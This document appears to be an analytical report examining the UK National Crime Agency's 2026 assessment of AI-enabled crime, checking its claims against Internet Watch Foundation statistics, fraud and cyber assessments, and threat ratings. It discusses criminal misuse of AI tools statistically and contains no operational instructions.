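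The Turing Institute's main proposal, an AI Crime Taskforce inside the NCA's National Cyber Crime Unit, would have helped with the missing numbers by collecting data from across UK law enforcement and logging criminal groups' use of AI. Under the proposal, the Home Office would pay for the taskforce, according to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce* (2025). Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency responds to AI crime warning* reported that the NCA promised to "closely examine" the recommendations. It is unclear whether the agency then created the taskforce.

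The researchers also wanted police intelligence to inform the testing of AI models. The AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, works on criminal misuse with government experts on serious crime. This may meet part of the second recommendation, but it is not a national log of offences.

To keep such a log, police would have to record whether AI was used in every relevant crime. Hong Kong's police had begun to do this for deepfake fraud, but not for blackmail. *LCQ11*, the Hong Kong government's reply to another legislator in July 2026, reports that police received 2,143 blackmail cases between January 2025 and May 2026. Officials could not say how many involved AI, because the police treat AI as a tool for committing blackmail and not as a separate category of crime.

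## The 2026 edition and its judgement that AI lowers the barrier to offending

The National Crime Agency made technology the main theme of its 2026 edition. In the foreword, Biggar wrote that technology was "no longer just an enabler" of serious and organised crime but was transforming its scale, sophistication and resilience. The agency said AI tools were helping people with little technical skill to offend. It did not repeat its 2025 judgement that criminals had yet to adopt generative AI widely.

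### What the agency attributes to technology and what to AI

The agency is almost certain (95% or more) that technological change is reshaping serious and organised crime at scale, but neither this judgement nor the following examples depend on criminals using AI. The agency's first example is social media, where offenders find victims and recruit specialists. It also describes custom-built drones that carry contraband into prisons, chemists who extract cocaine hidden in other materials, and fraudsters who used Starlink satellite internet after other providers had cut them off.

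The agency writes that AI tools and large language models "are lowering barriers to entry" by giving people with limited technical expertise the means to offend. It attaches no term from the probability yardstick to this claim, which reads as an observation. In its chapter on the next five years, however, the agency makes a similar claim as a forecast. It considers it "highly likely" (80 to 90%) that people who sell criminal tools or skills to offenders who lack them, known as crime as a service, will increasingly let low-skilled offenders use technologies such as AI. The two statements are compatible if the process has already begun, but the agency gives no example of anyone who could not have offended without AI.

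The assessment is also inconsistent about tense. In the overview, offenders' adoption of AI "will enhance and enable" organised crime, while a nearly identical sentence in the chapter on online crime uses "continues to enhance and enable".

In the 2026 edition, the agency does not say whether criminal adoption of AI is still limited or has become widespread. Its closest statement is that criminal groups are "increasingly using" online platforms, encrypted communication and AI-enabled tools. Use could have increased a good deal since 2025 and still be uncommon.

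The 2026 edition also omits a second judgement from 2025, that generative AI amplifies existing risks and does not create new ones. The agency evidently still held that view about fraud. Eight days before the launch, the government published a fraud assessment by the National Assessment Centre (2026), the NCA unit that also compiles the annual assessment. The unit wrote that criminals were using generative AI to "enhance existing threats rather than create entirely new ones". The NCA may likewise have left out the adoption judgement without changing its mind, so the omission is weak evidence that adoption had become widespread.

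Biggar's launch speech, which the National Crime Agency published, contains even less about AI. In 2023 he had warned about AI, although the written assessment omitted it. In 2026 he mentioned it once, saying that "AI adds complexity and volume" to reports of child sexual abuse from technology companies. The agency received 92,000 of these reports in 2025, almost a third more than two years earlier, and by March 2026 it was receiving 2,000 a week. He did not say how many involved AI. He also said that technology was now "driving crime", but he was referring to technology as a whole.

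### The AI claims by crime

The table sets out the agency's main claims about AI outside its five-year outlook.

| Crime | The agency's claim | Time | Yardstick term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse | Offenders make increasingly realistic material, which appears to be getting more extreme | Present | None |
| Fraud | AI translates messages, improves scripts and tailors emails in bulk | Present | None |
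| Fraud, money laundering, organised immigration crime | Offenders use AI-made false documents to get past identity checks | Present | None |
| Cybercrime | AI-generated malware shows "incremental improvements" | Present | None |
| Share-price manipulation | Schemes will increase because of AI | Next year or two | Almost certainly |

The agency explains how AI might help fraudsters. Translation tools let groups abroad approach more people, and better scripts remove the mistakes that used to warn victims. AI can also vary the wording of each email to help it get past filters. These claims are plausible, but the agency gives no figures for them.

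None of the edition's case studies describes an offender using generative AI. The closest is that of Robert Chown, an IT worker in South London who posed online as a teenage boy to coerce children into sexual acts. Investigators found 204 entries in which he had used Google Translate to translate instructions into Russian and Polish. The agency does not call this AI, although Google Translate relies on machine learning. Chown overcame the language barrier with a free service much older than ChatGPT. Newer tools probably translate more naturally, but the agency does not estimate how much difference this makes to offenders.

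The claim about false documents is more concrete because the agency reports that offenders have used them, though it does not say how often. The malware claim is modest, and the agency does not link the improved malware to any attack.

The claim about share-price manipulation is the only one of these with a yardstick term, and it is a forecast. In a "pump and dump" scheme, offenders spread false news to raise the price of shares they hold, then sell. The agency saw a notable increase in 2025, which it linked to social media and bogus financial news sites. It mentions AI only as a reason for further growth. Checking the forecast would mean finding out whether these schemes had increased and whether AI was the cause.

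### Checking the Internet Watch Foundation's figures

The agency's only figures for what criminals produce with AI come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and match those in the charity's January announcement, *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026). IWF analysts confirmed 312,030 reports of child sexual abuse material in 2025, up 7%. They also found 3,440 AI-generated videos, of which 2,230 (65%) were Category A, the most serious of the three UK legal categories.

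The agency left out the announcement's figure for 2024, when analysts had found only 13 AI videos. The final count for 2025 was 3,443, about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos they assessed that year. This increase of more than 260-fold probably reflects a real change in the technology. In IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, an analyst describes an early, wholly synthetic video from 2024 as little more than a choppy succession of photos. By 2025, analysts were seeing photorealistic videos of known victims in new scenarios.

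The agency wrote that the Category A share suggested "a trend" towards more extreme AI material. One year's percentage can't show a trend, and 13 videos are too few to compare it with. Non-AI videos from 2025 are a better comparison, and 43% of them were Category A. The gap is similar for images. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* put 33% of AI images in Category A, against 23% of non-AI material. AI material was therefore more extreme than other material in 2025, but it is unclear whether it was becoming more extreme.

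The agency also wrote that AI imagery had contributed to the 7% rise in confirmed reports. This is true, but reports containing realistic AI material made up only about 1.5% of the rise. They increased by 298, from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025, according to IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), while confirmed reports overall increased by more than 20,000. A report usually covers one web address, however many images that address holds, so the number of reports may understate the amount of AI material.

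Part of the overall increase may come from a change in what the charity counts. IWF's *Types of Reports* explains that in 2025 analysts began acting on plain-text web addresses that point to abuse material. Previously, they could not class these addresses as criminal. The total also depends on the charity's own searches, which produced 63% of the reports it assessed in 2024.

The 2025 edition gives a total of 291,273 for 2024, which matches the figure in IWF's *Reports assessment* (290,637 web addresses and 636 reports from services for children). The 2026 edition gives 291,730, which matches the January 2026 IWF announcement that the agency used. IWF may have revised its count or made a typing error, but the difference of 457 hardly matters, since the increase in 2025 rounds to 7% either way. IWF later revised the 2025 total to 311,610.

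The number of AI still images found fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to 4,600 in 2025, even as the number of videos rose sharply. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 AI images and videos for 2025, only 14% more than in 2024, when nearly all of the total must have been still images. Offenders may have moved from images to video, or analysts may have searched in different places.

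### The law and the agency's statements since March 2026

The charity found 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). That is still below the roughly 7,000 for the whole of 2024, so part of the increase reverses the fall in 2025.

Creating, possessing or distributing abuse imagery was already illegal in the UK, whether or not AI had made it. In the IWF announcement, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said that possessing, supplying or modifying AI models trained or adapted to make such imagery would "soon be a crime". InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), relaying the Guardian, reported that by October UK law banned adapting or distributing models for this purpose, and that anyone who developed one could face up to five years in prison.

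The new law addresses one way AI lowers the barrier to this crime. According to the IWF, some offenders build models of known victims and share them, so that others who lack the skill to build a model can generate videos of the same child. Police can now act against someone for the model itself. The law may do less about websites that turn a single photograph of a child into an abuse video, especially if their operators are abroad.

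Ministers had also proposed to let the charity and AI developers test whether models can produce abuse imagery. Testers had risked committing an offence if a model produced such imagery. A further proposal would ban apps that digitally remove clothing from photographs.

The NCA has made at least two public statements about AI since the launch, both on abuse imagery. In late March, it said that policing could not tackle AI-generated abuse material alone and that industry had to stop it at source (Jacques, 2026, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*). In July, the agency and the charity warned parents that offenders were turning growing numbers of shared photos and videos into abuse material (Muncaster, 2026, *NCA Issues Warning to Parents As Shared Child Photos Exploited by AI*). They advised parents to make their accounts private or share pictures only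 with close friends.

Reports from children support that warning. By October 2026, 420 children had told the Report Remove service that someone appeared to have faked or altered a picture of them to make it explicit, according to InternetUA. The figure for all of 2025 was 397.

### The five-year outlook

The agency's outlook covers AI companion apps, which are chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. The agency thinks it likely (55 to 75%) that organised crime groups will build their own to draw out private information for extortion. It also thinks that legitimate apps pose a risk because many store intimate conversations insecurely. In August 2025, 117 badly configured chatbots were found to be exposing users' explicit fantasies.

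In a 2025 UK survey, 36% of respondents had used an AI companion at least once, so criminals would have plenty of people to target, but the agency cites no case of extortion through such an app. Stealing data from a poorly secured app would be much easier than building a popular one, so the risk from legitimate apps seems more immediate.

On cybercrime, the agency wrote that AI was already finding software weaknesses faster and would automate parts of attacks. That forecast came true within months. On 24 November 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using AI agents with software that security teams had designed to test their own defences.

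The outlook also covers criminal trials. The agency thinks offenders are likely to use deepfakes to create false alibis, or to discredit judges, jurors or witnesses. It is equally concerned that juries will give less weight to genuine footage, such as CCTV, once realistic fakes become common. This could lead to acquittals where there is too little other evidence. The agency cites no trial in which either has happened.

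The 2026 edition did not repeat the agency's forecast that people would be unable to detect deepfakes by 2029. It made the much safer prediction that detection technology would almost certainly lag behind generative AI "at times". Elsewhere, it described AI imagery as already "indistinguishable from real imagery". Taken literally, this means the 2029 forecast had come true for images three years early, but the agency again cited no tests.

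### Lower barriers and an unchanged threat

The National Crime Agency found no growth in 2025 in the threat from crimes that depend on AI tools. Growth would be expected if the tools were helping more people to offend. The agency rated nine crimes, and the table shows the six for which threat or harm changed in 2024 or 2025.

| Crime | Threat in 2024 | Threat in 2025 | Harm in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
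| Child sexual abuse | Up | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Cybercrime | Unchanged | Unchanged | Up |
| Fraud | Up | Unchanged | Up |
| Drugs | Up | Up | Up |
| Illicit finance | Up | Up | Unchanged |
| Organised immigration crime | Up | Up | Unchanged |

The three crimes most closely associated with AI show no increase in threat. The rise in the overall threat came from drugs, illicit finance and organised immigration crime. The agency attributes the rise in immigration crime, for example, to higher demand and to smugglers putting more people in each boat. It does not list AI-made documents as a cause, though they may have contributed.

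The harm from cybercrime rose because of a few very damaging attacks, including one on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover that cost the UK economy an estimated £1.9 billion, so the increase does not show that AI has lowered the barrier either. The agency says English-speaking attackers benefited from being native speakers and from understanding their victims. These are human advantages, and AI translation should make them less important.

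The agency doesn't mention AI when it explains the harm from fraud either. Losses from investment fraud rose by 55% in the first half of 2025, to £97.7 million, and the agency links the rise to online advertisements and record cryptocurrency prices. It attributes part of the growth in card fraud to criminals who talk victims into revealing one-time passcodes. Criminals could have used AI for the advertisements or the conversations, but the agency doesn't say they did.

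The agency said that cybercriminals' "overall capabilities" did not increase in 2025, which is the hardest of its statements to reconcile with lower barriers. If AI gives unskilled people new capabilities, the total should rise at least a little. The agency may have meant that established groups had not become more capable, or that the newcomers were too few or too weak to change its rating. For child sexual abuse and fraud, it said only that there was no "substantial" change, which allows for a small one.

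Another possibility is that the barrier was already low. The National Assessment Centre thinks it highly likely that a growing range of ready-made products has opened fraud to less skilled criminals. These products include stolen data, fake identity kits and phishing kits, which help offenders imitate a bank's messages or website. AI may make phishing kits more effective without bringing in many people who couldn't have used them before.

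The same fraud assessment makes a stronger claim about AI than the annual one does, saying that language models, used with phishing kits, are "highly likely" to be causing significant growth in the volume and sophistication of phishing. Phishing can grow in this way while the overall threat from fraud stays level, because filters and banks may stop many of the additional attempts. The Crime Survey's estimate of fraud rose by 7.6% in the year to September 2025, but the rise was not statistically significant.

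The fraud assessment also says the fraud threat likely rose between 2023 and 2025. This is consistent with the "No Change" rating for 2025, because the NCA recorded an increase in 2024. But the assessment is hardly independent support for the NCA's claims about AI. The same unit wrote both documents, the phishing claim cites an internal NCA report, and the only AI case the assessment describes is the Arup video meeting from early 2024.

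The ratings also depend on what the NCA can detect. The police inspectorate has found that the agency's IT was not fit for purpose. Poor systems could make it harder to spot AI use in seized devices and intelligence, so analysts may have missed some of the change. However, the finding is not evidence that offenders have become more capable.

The NCSC's more recent judgements suggest how AI could lower barriers without giving attackers new capabilities. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient, but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. In November the centre added that AI agents were making attacks cheaper, but were exploiting no new weaknesses and giving the typical attacker "no new capability", as Martin reported.

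Attacks that are easier to mount can still do serious damage where defences are weak. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC warned that the UK faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, because organisations had economised on technology and left old weaknesses in place. The NCSC saw a rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but this does not show that the NCA's ratings were wrong, because they cover the year to September 2025.
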